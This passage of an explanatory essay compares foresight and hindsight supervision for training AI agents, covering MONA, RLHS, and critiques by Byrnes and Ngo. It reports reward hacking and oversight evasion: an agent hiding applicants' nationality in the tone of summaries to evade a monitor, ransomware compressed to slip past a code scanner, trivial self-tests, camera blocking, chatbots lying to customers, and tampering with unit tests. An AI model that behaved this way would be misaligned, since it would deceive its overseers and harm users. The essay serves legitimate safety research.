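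The theorem puts a lower bound on how much a safe objective has to say. Let $r^*$ be what the designers want and $\hat r$ the objective they give the agent. For a highly capable agent to perform at or above a safety threshold $V^\dagger$,

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\varepsilon)\big).$$

The left side is the number of bits of information that $\hat r$ carries about $r^*$. On the right, $\varepsilon$ is roughly the value the same agent would produce if it maximised an arbitrary objective, and $p$ is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probabilities are, and it grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. Dividing by a tiny $p$ makes the bound much larger, because the objective has to identify many safe outcomes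 in case most turn out to be unreachable. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the objective might need to identify millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem assumes that the designers fix the objective in advance and that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. A second version relaxes the second assumption by grouping similar outcomes. The result gives a reason to distrust fixed objectives that score outcomes, but that is only half of the case for foresight. The remedies that Marklund and colleagues propose are to limit the agent's capabilities and to keep updating its objective. They also point out that scoring outcomes lets a designer reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

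### Keeping the agent where people can judge it

Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that people can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight. Much safety research tries to widen that area, for example by giving evaluators AI assistants. MONA leaves the area as it is and removes the agent's incentive to pursue strategies outside it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces whatever led to high rewards, whether or not anybody understands why it worked. Under MONA, the only foresight in training comes from the evaluator. The agent therefore has no reason to learn a step that sets up an obscure later advantage, even if it can see the advantage and the evaluator would never have detected the trick.

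Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a company that trains an agent to make money using a computer. The agent discovers that it can email ransomware to people, and a monitor that scans outgoing code catches it. If the company penalises each detection and continues ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the monitor misses it. With MONA, the agent gets no extra reward for compressing the code, because compressed code looks no more useful to the evaluator than uncompressed code. This holds even if nobody anticipated that compression could hide the code.

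The usual alternative is to patch the reward whenever somebody notices bad behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to stop working eventually, because people must notice the behaviour, find a fix that doesn't ruin the agent, and replace the agent before it does serious damage. They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

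The argument assumes that people can judge single actions more accurately than long sequences, and that a one-action hack usually does less harm than a longer one. Both assumptions are plausible, and designers can make them more likely to hold by keeping the steps small. But a very capable agent might do a lot of damage in one step, and Farquhar and colleagues admit that they don't know how short the steps would have to be. A bad plan may also make sense to the evaluator.

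### Easy tests for easy programs

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. To isolate the effect of myopic optimization, they gave both methods the same feedback.

In the first setting, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. It wrote ten tests for a short Python problem, then a program meant to solve the problem and pass the tests. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. The program's reward was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

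After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was exploiting the gap. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its program returned the list unchanged. The tests were correct, and the program passed them all. Later in training, the agent mostly wrote programs that returned a constant. The MONA agent solved the sorting problem with Python's built-in sorting function.

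The pattern held across ten training runs with different random choices. The ordinary agents earned more measured reward, but their programs did worse on good tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agents also tried easy tests during training. They didn't adopt them because the reward for passing a test went only to the program, so writing an easy test earned no more than writing a demanding one.

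The prompt told the agent that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution, because Gemini was already so good at these problems that training would otherwise have had nothing to improve. Without that prompt, the ordinary agent still learned to hack and the MONA agent learned nothing new. The difference in hacking therefore doesn't depend on the prompt, but MONA's scores rose because the model was recovering a skill that the prompt had suppressed.

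### Nationality in the tone of a summary

For the loan experiment, the researchers generated applications in which nationality was a perfect guide to the right answer. They marked an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, and then flipped 30% of the labels at random. Finally, they made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" label English. The agent earned 1 for matching the label and −1 for missing it, so an agent that looked only at cash flow could average

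$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4.$$

The designers wanted the agent to settle for 0.4 because they thought decisions that ignored nationality were fairer. The agent summarised the application, then made its decision from the summary alone. A monitor read the summary and penalised any hint of nationality.

In all five seeds, the ordinary agent scored well above 0.4 while the monitor penalised almost nothing. To find out how the agent did this, the researchers switched the applicants' nationalities and left everything else the same. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed at about 0.4.

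The ordinary agent had hidden nationality in the tone of its summaries. One Welsh applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent described her debt-to-income ratio as very low and her job as stable. When the researchers changed her nationality to English, the agent gave the same figures but wrote that she had hardly any money left over and that her employment history should be verified.

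Farquhar and colleagues present this as a case of an agent learning to hide its reasoning from a monitor, but a mistake in one of their experiments complicates that reading. They accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the agent earned more for mentioning nationality, yet it still left nationality out and conveyed it by tone. They suspect that Gemini was reluctant to mention nationality before training began. The experiment does show that rewarding outcomes can teach a model to pass on information in a form that a monitor misses, but not that pressure from the monitor caused the hiding.

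They also tested whether the trick required two steps by giving the summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in training, the copy did nearly as well with them as the agent did, so slanting the summary was enough. Later, the agent understood its own hints better than the copy did, which means the two steps had become coordinated.

### The blocked camera

The third setting is the small grid where an agent can push one block in front of a camera and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from data the MONA team released. The runs used PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm.

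| | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary reinforcement learning** | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| **MONA** | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Heath took these numbers from the released files and didn't repeat the full training runs, so they confirm what the original team recorded but aren't an independent replication.

In a follow-up test, Farquhar and colleagues checked whether MONA had merely kept the agent from ever discovering the hack. They started with an agent that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA. The agent unlearned the hack and did the task properly, in about as many steps as an agent starting from nothing.

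The evaluator in this setting was close to ideal. The researchers calculated its approval from a policy that already did the task as intended, so its forecasts were guaranteed to be right, although MONA also worked when they contained some noise. A human evaluating payment software would not have such a policy.

### Settings built to go wrong

Farquhar and colleagues designed all three settings so that ordinary training would go wrong in a way that was easy to see. They also built a fourth setting, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning for a penny, but it didn't. The agents did try to collude, and some opened with a bid of 0.0001 or 0.01 to signal how much they were willing to pay, but they always returned to honest bidding, as they did under MONA. The researchers attribute this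 to the learning setup and report it in an appendix.

The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary training produces multi-step hacks, but they are good evidence that whether an agent learns to hack can depend on whether late rewards reinforce early steps, even when the feedback is the same. We also learn little from them about how MONA would do on a task with hundreds of steps, because the language-model episodes were only two steps long.

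The experiments mainly test myopic optimization. They hardly address the payments manager's choice between rating now and rating in a month, because the evaluators knew the same things under both methods. The exception is a side experiment with the loan task, in which hacking returned when the approval depended on a simulated outcome.

Some evidence suggests that a MONA agent can outdo its evaluator. A reader of Farquhar and colleagues' blog post asked whether the evaluator might as well pick the actions itself. A co-author replied that true performance rose during MONA training in both language-model experiments. In the loan task, the agent and the monitor began as the same model, so the agent became better than the model they both started from. However, some of the feedback came from the loan labels, so the agent wasn't learning only from the monitor's judgement.

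### Move 37 and other costs

MONA doesn't stop single-step hacks. In the programming task, some agents wrote a long chain of if-statements that checked which test was running and returned the expected answer. The length penalty happened to outweigh the benefit of doing this. Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with methods that help evaluators judge individual steps.

Measured reward also falls under MONA, almost by definition, because only ordinary training maximises total reward. A company that compares the two agents on training reward will usually prefer the ordinary one, even when it is worse at the real task. In the programming experiment, the researchers could see the difference only because they had held back a set of good tests.

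The most serious drawback is losing good strategies that nobody can recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA. Go has a perfect reward, but when the reward is imperfect, a baffling strategy with a high score may be a real discovery, or it may score well only because the reward is wrong in unfamiliar situations. People can't always tell which, and sometimes they won't think to check.

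A MONA agent can work faster than any person and on a larger scale. It can also earn approval for a strategy people wouldn't have thought of by explaining why it should work. A Go program that could have convinced the experts of Move 37 beforehand would have earned approval for playing it. MONA rules out learning moves that nobody could have justified to the evaluator in time.

Christiano described the same dilemma in an interview with 80,000 Hours. An AI system recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with physics that nobody can follow. People can build it and see what happens, or they can refuse, which means "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do". Rating actions by foresight alone amounts to refusing, which is easier to defend for the accelerator than for a retry rule that the company can switch off.

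Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They thought people could still detect and patch most reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm, and they advised trying better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where a developer can't tolerate even a few disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. In the comments on their post, one of them added that there wasn't much serious reward hacking at the time. The advice depends on that remaining true, and by March 2026 Marklund and colleagues could cite reports of agents that modified unit tests to improve their benchmark results.

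### Follow-up since 2025

According to the same discussion, the experiments stayed small because the team had tried more realistic settings at the start of the project and found it very hard to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. One author expected this to have become easier, but said the core team had moved on to other work and hoped others would continue.

That author also slightly relaxed the ban on the evaluator seeing outcomes. If the agent operates a computer, the evaluator would see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. This seemed safe, and it would prevent silly errors like approving a click on a restaurant's menu when the task is to book a table.

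Little follow-up work has been published. Heath studies only the camera grid, and the new training runs replace the ideal evaluator with learned ones but are hundreds of times shorter than the originals. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning on long, realistic tasks. Such a comparison would show how much less useful work an agent does when its evaluators have to see the point of every step in advance.

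## The case for showing evaluators what happened

A manager who rates a retry rule before seeing its results is rating a belief about the rule, which the assistant that wrote the proposal helped to shape. People who want evaluators to see results argue that training on such beliefs rewards an AI system for raising false hopes. They also expect this training to hold back any agent that understands its work better than the evaluator does.

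### Rewarding false hopes

Good advice from a chatbot pays off only after the conversation, when the person acts on it. If the conversation ends at time $k$, Liang and colleagues define the person's utility over the next $N$ steps as

$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where $r$ is the benefit at each step, given the state of the world $s_t$ and the person's own action $a_t$. Nobody knows this sum when the conversation ends. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train chatbots on people's ratings, usually asks for a rating at that moment anyway. The rating then follows the foresight value, which depends on beliefs that the chatbot has just spent a whole conversation influencing.

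The conversation also affects the hindsight value, but only through what the person does next. A lie may lead them to buy the wrong television, but it can't change whether the television in the world model's simulation has the right screen.

In Liang and colleagues' shopping trials, a purchase scores −1 if the item lacks the required feature, and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable item scores the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid, so the best deal scores 1. Suppose a customer needs 8K resolution and none of the three televisions on offer has it. If the chatbot admits this, the customer buys nothing and the score is 0. If it claims that the cheapest set has 8K, the customer buys that set and is 90% sure of having found the best deal, but the purchase scores −1.

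| | The chatbot tells the truth | The chatbot lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Foresight value** | 0 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 |
| **Hindsight value, from a world model that hasn't read the conversation** | 0 | −1 |
| **Hindsight value, from a world model that has read it and is 90% convinced** | 0 | 0.8 |

The lie scores 0.8 higher than the truth in foresight ratings but 1 lower in independent hindsight ratings. If the world model's information about the televisions comes from the chatbot, the simulated outcome will match the chatbot's claim, and the lie will again score higher.

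An independent world model doesn't have to be very accurate. If it wrongly predicts that a brand has 8K screens, it would train the chatbot to recommend that brand, but nothing the chatbot says could make the error bigger. Liang and colleagues therefore argue that even the chatbot's own model of the world can supply the outcomes.

They also prove that a long enough look at the results is nearly as good as seeing everything. If an evaluator compares two policies by their first $N$ steps of consequences, the estimated difference in utility is off by at most

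$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 for $N = 0$, about 1.1 for $N = 20$ and about 0.05 for $N = 50$. The result is only about how long the evaluator watches. It takes for granted that the evaluator sees the consequences correctly, so it offers no protection against a doctored dashboard.

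### A simulated shop

The training method built on this idea is Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, or RLHS. Liang and colleagues tried it on chatbots that recommend products, restaurants and online courses. The chatbots were small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer and the outcomes and gave the feedback, so the training used no human ratings.

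In each shopping trial, the chatbot could see a table of three items with eight features each, and a simulated customer had to ask about them. Some entries read "not specified", so the chatbot could invent an answer that made the item look good. The customer visited two shops, decided what to buy and said which shop had served it better. It compared the shops right after the conversations for RLHF, but for RLHS it first learned how its purchase had turned out. Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight because the customer learns nothing about the items it didn't buy. Each advice task supplied 10,000 comparisons for training.

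These are the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Training algorithm and feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| **DPO, immediate** | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| **DPO, partial hindsight** | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| **PPO, immediate** | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| **PPO, partial hindsight** | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| **PPO, partial hindsight simulated by the chatbot's own model** | 0.49 | 0.12 |

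With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose almost to the maximum, but the average customer would have been better off buying nothing. Optimizing the ratings harder made customers worse off. PPO, which keeps generating new replies and raising their scores, did more harm than DPO, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons. The last row supports the claim about accuracy, since a much weaker world model still produced a chatbot that helped its customers on average.

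Some of the honesty carried over to other tasks. After Llama-3-8B was trained only on shopping data, its average accuracy on a group of tests for made-up facts rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with RLHS and fell to 0.43 with RLHF. RLHS also made the model slightly less inclined to flatter users, while RLHF made it slightly more inclined to do so. These changes are modest, but nothing in the shopping data was aimed at producing them.

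### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, one trained with immediate feedback and one with partial hindsight. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and questioned one of the chatbots about the items in a shop. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return their item. The regret rate was calculated from those choices.

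| | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| **Immediate rating** | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| **Hindsight rating** | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| **True utility** | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| **Regret rate** | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots received nearly the same rating at the end of the conversation, so a shop that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. Liang and colleagues found that people's immediate ratings of the RLHS chatbot correlated with how well those people had done, but they found no significant correlation for the RLHF chatbot. Immediate ratings can therefore be a fair guide to quality until someone trains a model to raise them.

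This is good evidence that foresight ratings can go badly wrong in conversations where the adviser knows the facts and the customer doesn't, but it is weaker evidence about people as trainers. To check whether their simulated customer was realistic, Liang and colleagues showed each of ten training scenarios to 30 people. The majority preferred the same shop as the model in all ten, and the model's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. With only ten scenarios, though, a model that agreed with the majority just 80% of the time would still match it in all ten about one time in nine.

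The outcomes, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, were also unusually easy to simulate. Predicting the double charges for the payments manager would be harder, because a world model would have to include the old refund routine and infer that the new retry rule conflicts with it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for long processes with complex causes.

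When agents act in software, designers can record the result instead of simulating it. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores each recorded action twice, once with only the history up to that point and once with the environment's response added. In a household text game, for example, the response might confirm that the agent has picked up the apple. The action's wording is identical both times, so any change in its score comes from the added result. Unlike a text game, the payments manager's dashboard may not report results truthfully.

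### A cheaper dishwasher and a biased loan decision

Hindsight shows what an action led to, but not always what a different action would have led to. One customer in Liang and colleagues' trials wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 model, and the customer bought it. It had the racks, so the customer had no reason to complain and never learned that the other model was $180 cheaper. Partial hindsight had trained this chatbot not to give false information about the item it was selling, but the chatbot could still leave out the alternatives.

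Results also mix skill with luck. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) points out that when training uses only outcomes, an agent gets the same reinforcement for a success it expected as for a fluke. It also gets the same penalty whether it saw a failure coming or was sure of success, although the overconfident agent is more likely to repeat the mistake. The paper proposes comparing the agent's own forecast with the result, which requires recording the forecast as well as the outcome.

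Farquhar and colleagues respond directly to RLHS. They don't dispute that hindsight can help with single-step hacks such as flattery, but they worry that it can also reward multi-step hacks. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they think it is safer to keep foresight ratings and catch single-step hacks by improving evaluators' judgement in other ways, such as giving them AI assistants.

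They cite their side experiment with loan applications as evidence. To set the approval for each summary, they had a frozen copy of the model read it and decide on the loan, then checked how that decision scored. The agent soon learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen copy acted on the hint, even though myopic optimization was used throughout.

The shop has the same vulnerability, since a chatbot's words influence the simulated customer, whose purchase determines the score. This did no harm there because the score measured what the customer needed. In the loan task, the score rewarded decisions based on nationality, which the designers didn't want. So the two experiments don't contradict each other. Keeping the conversation out of the world model stops a chatbot from distorting the forecast, but it can't correct a bad measure of success. Hindsight is safest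 where somebody can check the outcome against facts the agent can't influence.

### Work the evaluator can't follow

Foresight ratings may also make agents less capable. Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023) examines an earlier description of the idea now called MONA. In its example, an AI system is asked to design cheaper lidar, the laser sensors that some cars use to detect obstacles. The system thinks for a while without contact with the outside world, then proposes one step. As in MONA, it is trained on an evaluator's foresight rating of that step.

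Byrnes agrees that this avoids one real danger, accidentally rewarding small grabs for money or influence that nobody noticed. He objects to the alignment tax, the capability that a developer gives up for safety. For systems powerful enough to transform the economy, he suspects the tax is "potentially infinite", meaning that such a system couldn't do anything significant.

He argues that the system's incentives are strange. Even a lazy employee who doesn't care about a project knows that somebody will answer their email and that they will have to deal with the answer. Under this kind of training, the consequences of an email matter only if the evaluator anticipates them, so all the pressure to make the project succeed has to come from the evaluator's ability to recognise a useful step.

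Suppose the system is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. That might be the right question, but an evaluator who hasn't followed the project can't tell. The system has no reason of its own to prefer the useful question, so the evaluator must be able to pick it out from thousands or even a million similar ones that would achieve nothing, not just confirm that it is reasonable. Byrnes thinks this could require evaluators to redo much of the project themselves.

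Steps meant to gather information are even harder to judge. In another of Byrnes's examples, the system says it is unsure about a legal limit on laser pulses and asks to buy the official safety standard for $225. The purchase is worthwhile only if the system really is unsure, and it may be saying so because evaluators like to hear it. Without some way to read what the system knows, evaluators can't tell whether a step resolves its confusion, so they can reward the step only for looking informative. Byrnes also makes the familiar point that evaluators who don't see results will miss good moves that no human can understand beforehand, such as AlphaGo's Move 37.

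The payments company could easily run into this. After three months working in the code, the assistant suspects that something odd happens to refunds, and it asks to record one extra field for a week before anyone changes the retry rule. The manager sees a week's delay and no obvious benefit, so he or she gives the proposal a low rating. The week's records would have shown the conflict that later causes the double charges, and if the manager had seen them before rating the proposal, the rating would have been high.

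The explanations and long evaluations that MONA permits would help with the bolts, but less with the safety standard, because the explanation may itself be untrue.

It is unclear how much of the argument applies to current systems. Byrnes assumes that powerful AI will learn mainly by trial and error, roughly as a person does over a lifetime, and warns that his conclusions might not carry over to language models. He thought the tax might be zero or even negative for the systems of 2023, and worried that his objections had good answers he hadn't found. A language model has already learned a good deal of engineering from text, so it might ask the bolt supplier the right question without an evaluator having to pick that question out of a million others. The two-step language-model tasks in the MONA experiments can't settle this, because they were too short for the agent to build up knowledge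 that its evaluator lacked.

### Whether to pay before the failures show

Early in 2025, one of MONA's authors and a sceptical researcher argued about what is lost by using MONA, in the comments on *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI safety* (2025), a guide from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The author said that a company could use MONA in production almost immediately, because the training had been about as hard to run as ordinary reinforcement learning. He still advised waiting, as he and his co-authors had in the paper, because MONA carried an alignment tax of unknown size.

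The sceptic thought that research on MONA would probably make little difference. Companies would shorten their training horizons on their own if long-term optimization caused visible trouble, and they wouldn't accept a worse product if it didn't. He didn't expect serious multi-step hacks that nobody could see from the systems that will soon do much of the work in AI safety research. He would rather accept the same loss of performance from using weaker models, or from safeguards that limit the damage an untrustworthy model can do. He said he would change his mind if MONA turned out to reduce performance only a tiny amount, or if somebody produced decent evidence of invisible hacks that could lead to catastrophe and that MONA would prevent.

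The MONA author replied that a company can notice that MONA helps without having noticed the problem it fixes. Suppose ordinary training teaches a coding agent to leave out error checks because the program runs faster without them. The software fails from time to time, and everybody blames the difficulty of anticipating everything. If the company also trains an agent with MONA, it may notice that far fewer bugs trace back to that agent's code. It would then have a commercial reason to switch, even though nobody had identified the missing checks as a reward hack.

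The sceptic found this plausible, and more plausible once long-term optimization started to cause failures in real products. The two then disagreed mainly about timing. The author expected a company's first attempt at MONA to go badly unless people practised beforehand, especially at supplying the approval. He called supplying approval by far the biggest open question and said he didn't think anyone had tried to answer it.

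Waiting seems reasonable as long as failures are visible and easy to repair. However, the number of reward hacks people report is a poor guide to the number they miss. The comparison the author described would be more informative because it counts bugs in finished software, which doesn't require anyone to recognise a hack. It would also measure the tax.

### Moving the problem into the evaluator

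The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a more basic objection in 2020, which Farquhar and colleagues cite. He doubted that foresight ratings add enough safety to justify their drawbacks. He argued that either the evaluator predicts an action's consequences well, which brings back the dangers of training on consequences, or the evaluator predicts them badly and the agent never becomes very good.

Ngo first points out that ordinary training lets the evaluator wait for results before judging an action. If an agent sends an email and nobody can tell whether it was a good idea, the evaluator can give it 0. When a helpful answer arrives, the evaluator rates that moment highly, and training passes some of the credit back to the email. With a myopic agent, the evaluator has to judge the email immediately. Ngo accepts that plans lasting decades require predictions under any method, because nobody can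 wait that long to train a model. But he sees no reason to rate actions without their results when those results arrive within a month.

He then shows that any set of approval ratings has an equivalent in ordinary rewards. Let $M(s,a)$ be the approval for action $a$ in state $s$, and let $s'$ be the next state. Define the reward

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a').$$

An agent that maximises the discounted total of these rewards values each action at exactly $M(s,a)$, because the term that $R$ subtracts is the discounted value of continuing from $s'$. Suppose an action has an approval of 10, the best next action has an approval of 8, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The discounted value of continuing is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the reward is 10 − 7.2 = 2.8, and adding back the 7.2 gives 10. The long-sighted agent and the myopic agent therefore prefer the same actions. Both also benefit from thinking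 about the distant future, since the approval depends on it.

The equation is correct, but, as Ngo says, it assumes that the agent can't interfere with its ratings. If an agent can falsify a future reward, the long-sighted version has a reason to work towards doing so, while the myopic version doesn't. Ngo thought this wouldn't matter in practice because he expected tampering to be too difficult for an agent to discover by accident. The apple-gathering agents did discover it, but in an environment where it was easy to find.

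Other researchers replied that the equation proves less than it appears to. A set of random approval ratings also has an equivalent reward function, and nobody would expect an agent trained on random ratings to plot to gain power. The danger depends on how evaluators arrive at their ratings and which mistakes they tend to make. Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, argued that small mistakes in a reward can make a catastrophe worth pursuing, whereas small mistakes in approval rarely do. His example was an agent in a boat-racing game that drove in circles because this earned points. A person rating each turn of the wheel wouldn't have approved.

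Ngo's main argument concerns manipulation. An agent might write bestselling novels one paragraph at a time, while an evaluator rates each paragraph by how good the finished book will be. If the agent has planned a novel full of pro-AI propaganda, the evaluator has to predict the rest of the book, including the propaganda, to judge the first paragraph properly. The predicted propaganda persuades the evaluator even though the agent hasn't written it yet. The evaluator then rates the first paragraph a little higher, and training reinforces the habit of planning such books.

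Ngo argues that a prediction vague enough to leave out the persuasive details would be too vague to support difficult work. If the agent is building a rocket, the evaluator can't approve of making particular bolts without knowing months ahead that the rocket will need them. Ngo expects engineering to depend on exact details even more than persuasion does, so a forecast detailed enough to train a rocket builder would also be detailed enough to reproduce the propaganda.

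Shah had two answers. One was that the evaluator could be more capable than the agent, for instance a person working with several AI assistants, and so harder to fool. The other was that the evaluator could watch a whole sequence of actions before rating each one. Ngo pointed out that the second answer gives up the protection against tampering. If the first ten actions deceive the evaluator about the eleventh state, an evaluator who has watched them all will approve of all ten. MONA, which Shah and his co-authors published in 2025, rules out ratings of this kind.

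The novel shows that foresight ratings can be manipulated in principle, but the manipulation depends on a very exact forecast. Farquhar and colleagues expect that evaluators will usually judge how useful a step is without seeing or working out what the agent does afterwards. A manager can approve a plan to write tests before changing the retry rule without imagining any of the tests, and an evaluator who never imagines the details can't be swayed by them. But that evaluator also gives weaker guidance when the details determine whether a step was worth taking, as they do for Ngo's rocket bolts.

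## Process and outcome supervision in mathematics and computer use

Researchers have spent years training language models on judgments of individual steps and on final results, first in mathematics and lately in web browsing. Most of their experiments don't directly show how much worse an AI system gets when its evaluators ignore results, because the step judges learned from final results.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

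In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared process and outcome supervision on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter language model. One version learned to imitate worked solutions written by people, which counts as process supervision because the solutions show what good steps look like. Another version wrote its own solutions and was trained only on those that ended in the right number.

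The researchers measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose reasoning contains at least one faulty step. Each model generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked the one to submit.

| How the model learned | What picked the solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
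|---|---|---|---|
| **Final answers only** | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| **Worked solutions** | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| **Final answers only** | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| **Worked solutions** | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| **Worked solutions** | Reward model trained on human step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| **Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning on whole solutions** | Reward model trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
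| **Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning on single steps** | Reward model trained on human step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers produced almost as many right answers as training on worked solutions, and it needed only one to four tokens (short pieces of text) of human labelling per question instead of hundreds. But the reasoning was often bad. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses every two days. The model correctly worked out that he uses six a day, then reasoned that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get the right answer, 12.

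The last row of the table is the closest thing to MONA in this study. The model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and continued from there. Each step was its own episode, so it got no credit for what came later. This myopic version did about as well as the version that learned from whole solutions. The trace errors are too noisy to separate the two, since the 3.8% figure could be anywhere from 0.5% to 7.1% depending on whether one or both human raters had to spot the mistake.

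However, the people who supplied the step labels judged with hindsight. They saw the model's whole attempt alongside a reference solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step also counted as a major mistake if it had to be undone to reach the right answer. The payments manager would be in the same position if given a finished, working version of the software before rating the first edit.

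The reward model trained only on final answers produced assessments of individual steps that matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model to learn than working out the answer. They warn against expecting the same result elsewhere, because in mathematics a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer, whereas in other work a bad step, such as manipulating a user, may lead to a better rating.

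Human step labels made a clearer difference on harder problems. *LeanPRM* (2026) recounts that Lightman and colleagues scaled up the approach in 2023, training a reward model on 800,000 human labels for individual steps. With this model, their system solved 78% of a representative sample from MATH, a set of challenging problems. It did significantly better than with outcome supervision, in its answers as well as its reasoning.

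### DeepSeek goes back to final answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek then got excellent results without judging steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model, R1-Zero, whose reward gave equal weight to a correct result and to putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. A program checked the result by comparing the answer with the known one or by running the code against test cases. Neither part of the reward depended on the quality of the reasoning. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

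DeepSeek had tried step judges and dropped them early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the company's reasons. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned judge is also prone to reward hacking, and retraining it to keep up complicates the process.

The first two reasons describe a real disadvantage of foresight ratings. Byrnes's evaluator has the same difficulty with the bolt supplier, though here everything relevant is on the page. The point about hacking also applies to learned models that score final outcomes, and DeepSeek avoided *all* learned reward models for reasoning tasks. It preferred a fixed program with access to the right answer. This supports using reliable checks, and it favours outcomes only where they can be reliably checked.

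DeepSeek's experience outside mathematics supports this. To make the final R1 model helpful in ordinary conversation, the company used a learned model of human preferences, but only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because it had found that more could lead to reward hacking. It also did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering, because checking each result took too long. The payments manager has both problems, since results take a month to arrive and there is no answer key to check them against.

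DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was hard to read. To make R1's reasoning easier for people to follow, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, even though its tests showed that this slightly reduced performance.

### What a theorem says about missing step rewards

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from one score per solution takes only modestly more data than learning from step labels. The usual argument for step labels is that a learner given one score for a fifty-step solution can't tell which steps earned it, so we would expect it to need far more data.

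In their model, a run has $H$ steps, and each action $a_h$ in state $s_h$ earns a true reward $r^*(s_h,a_h)$. A learner with process supervision sees every one of these rewards, while a learner with outcome supervision sees only their total, $R$. The second learner can estimate the missing rewards by choosing, from a class $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, the one that best explains the totals:

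$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{(\tau, R)} \Big( \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - R \Big)^2,$$

where $\tau$ is a recorded run. It then trains on $\hat r$ as if somebody had supplied the step rewards.

This works because different runs pass through the same states. Suppose that several runs share a halfway state. Starting with A and finishing with C earns 0.7, A followed by D earns 0.5, and B followed by C earns 0.4. Finishing with D instead of C therefore lowers the reward by 0.2, so B followed by D must earn 0.2, even though nobody has tried it. The learner can work this out without knowing how the reward divides between the two halves.

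The theorem bounds the error in the estimated value of any policy $\pi$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

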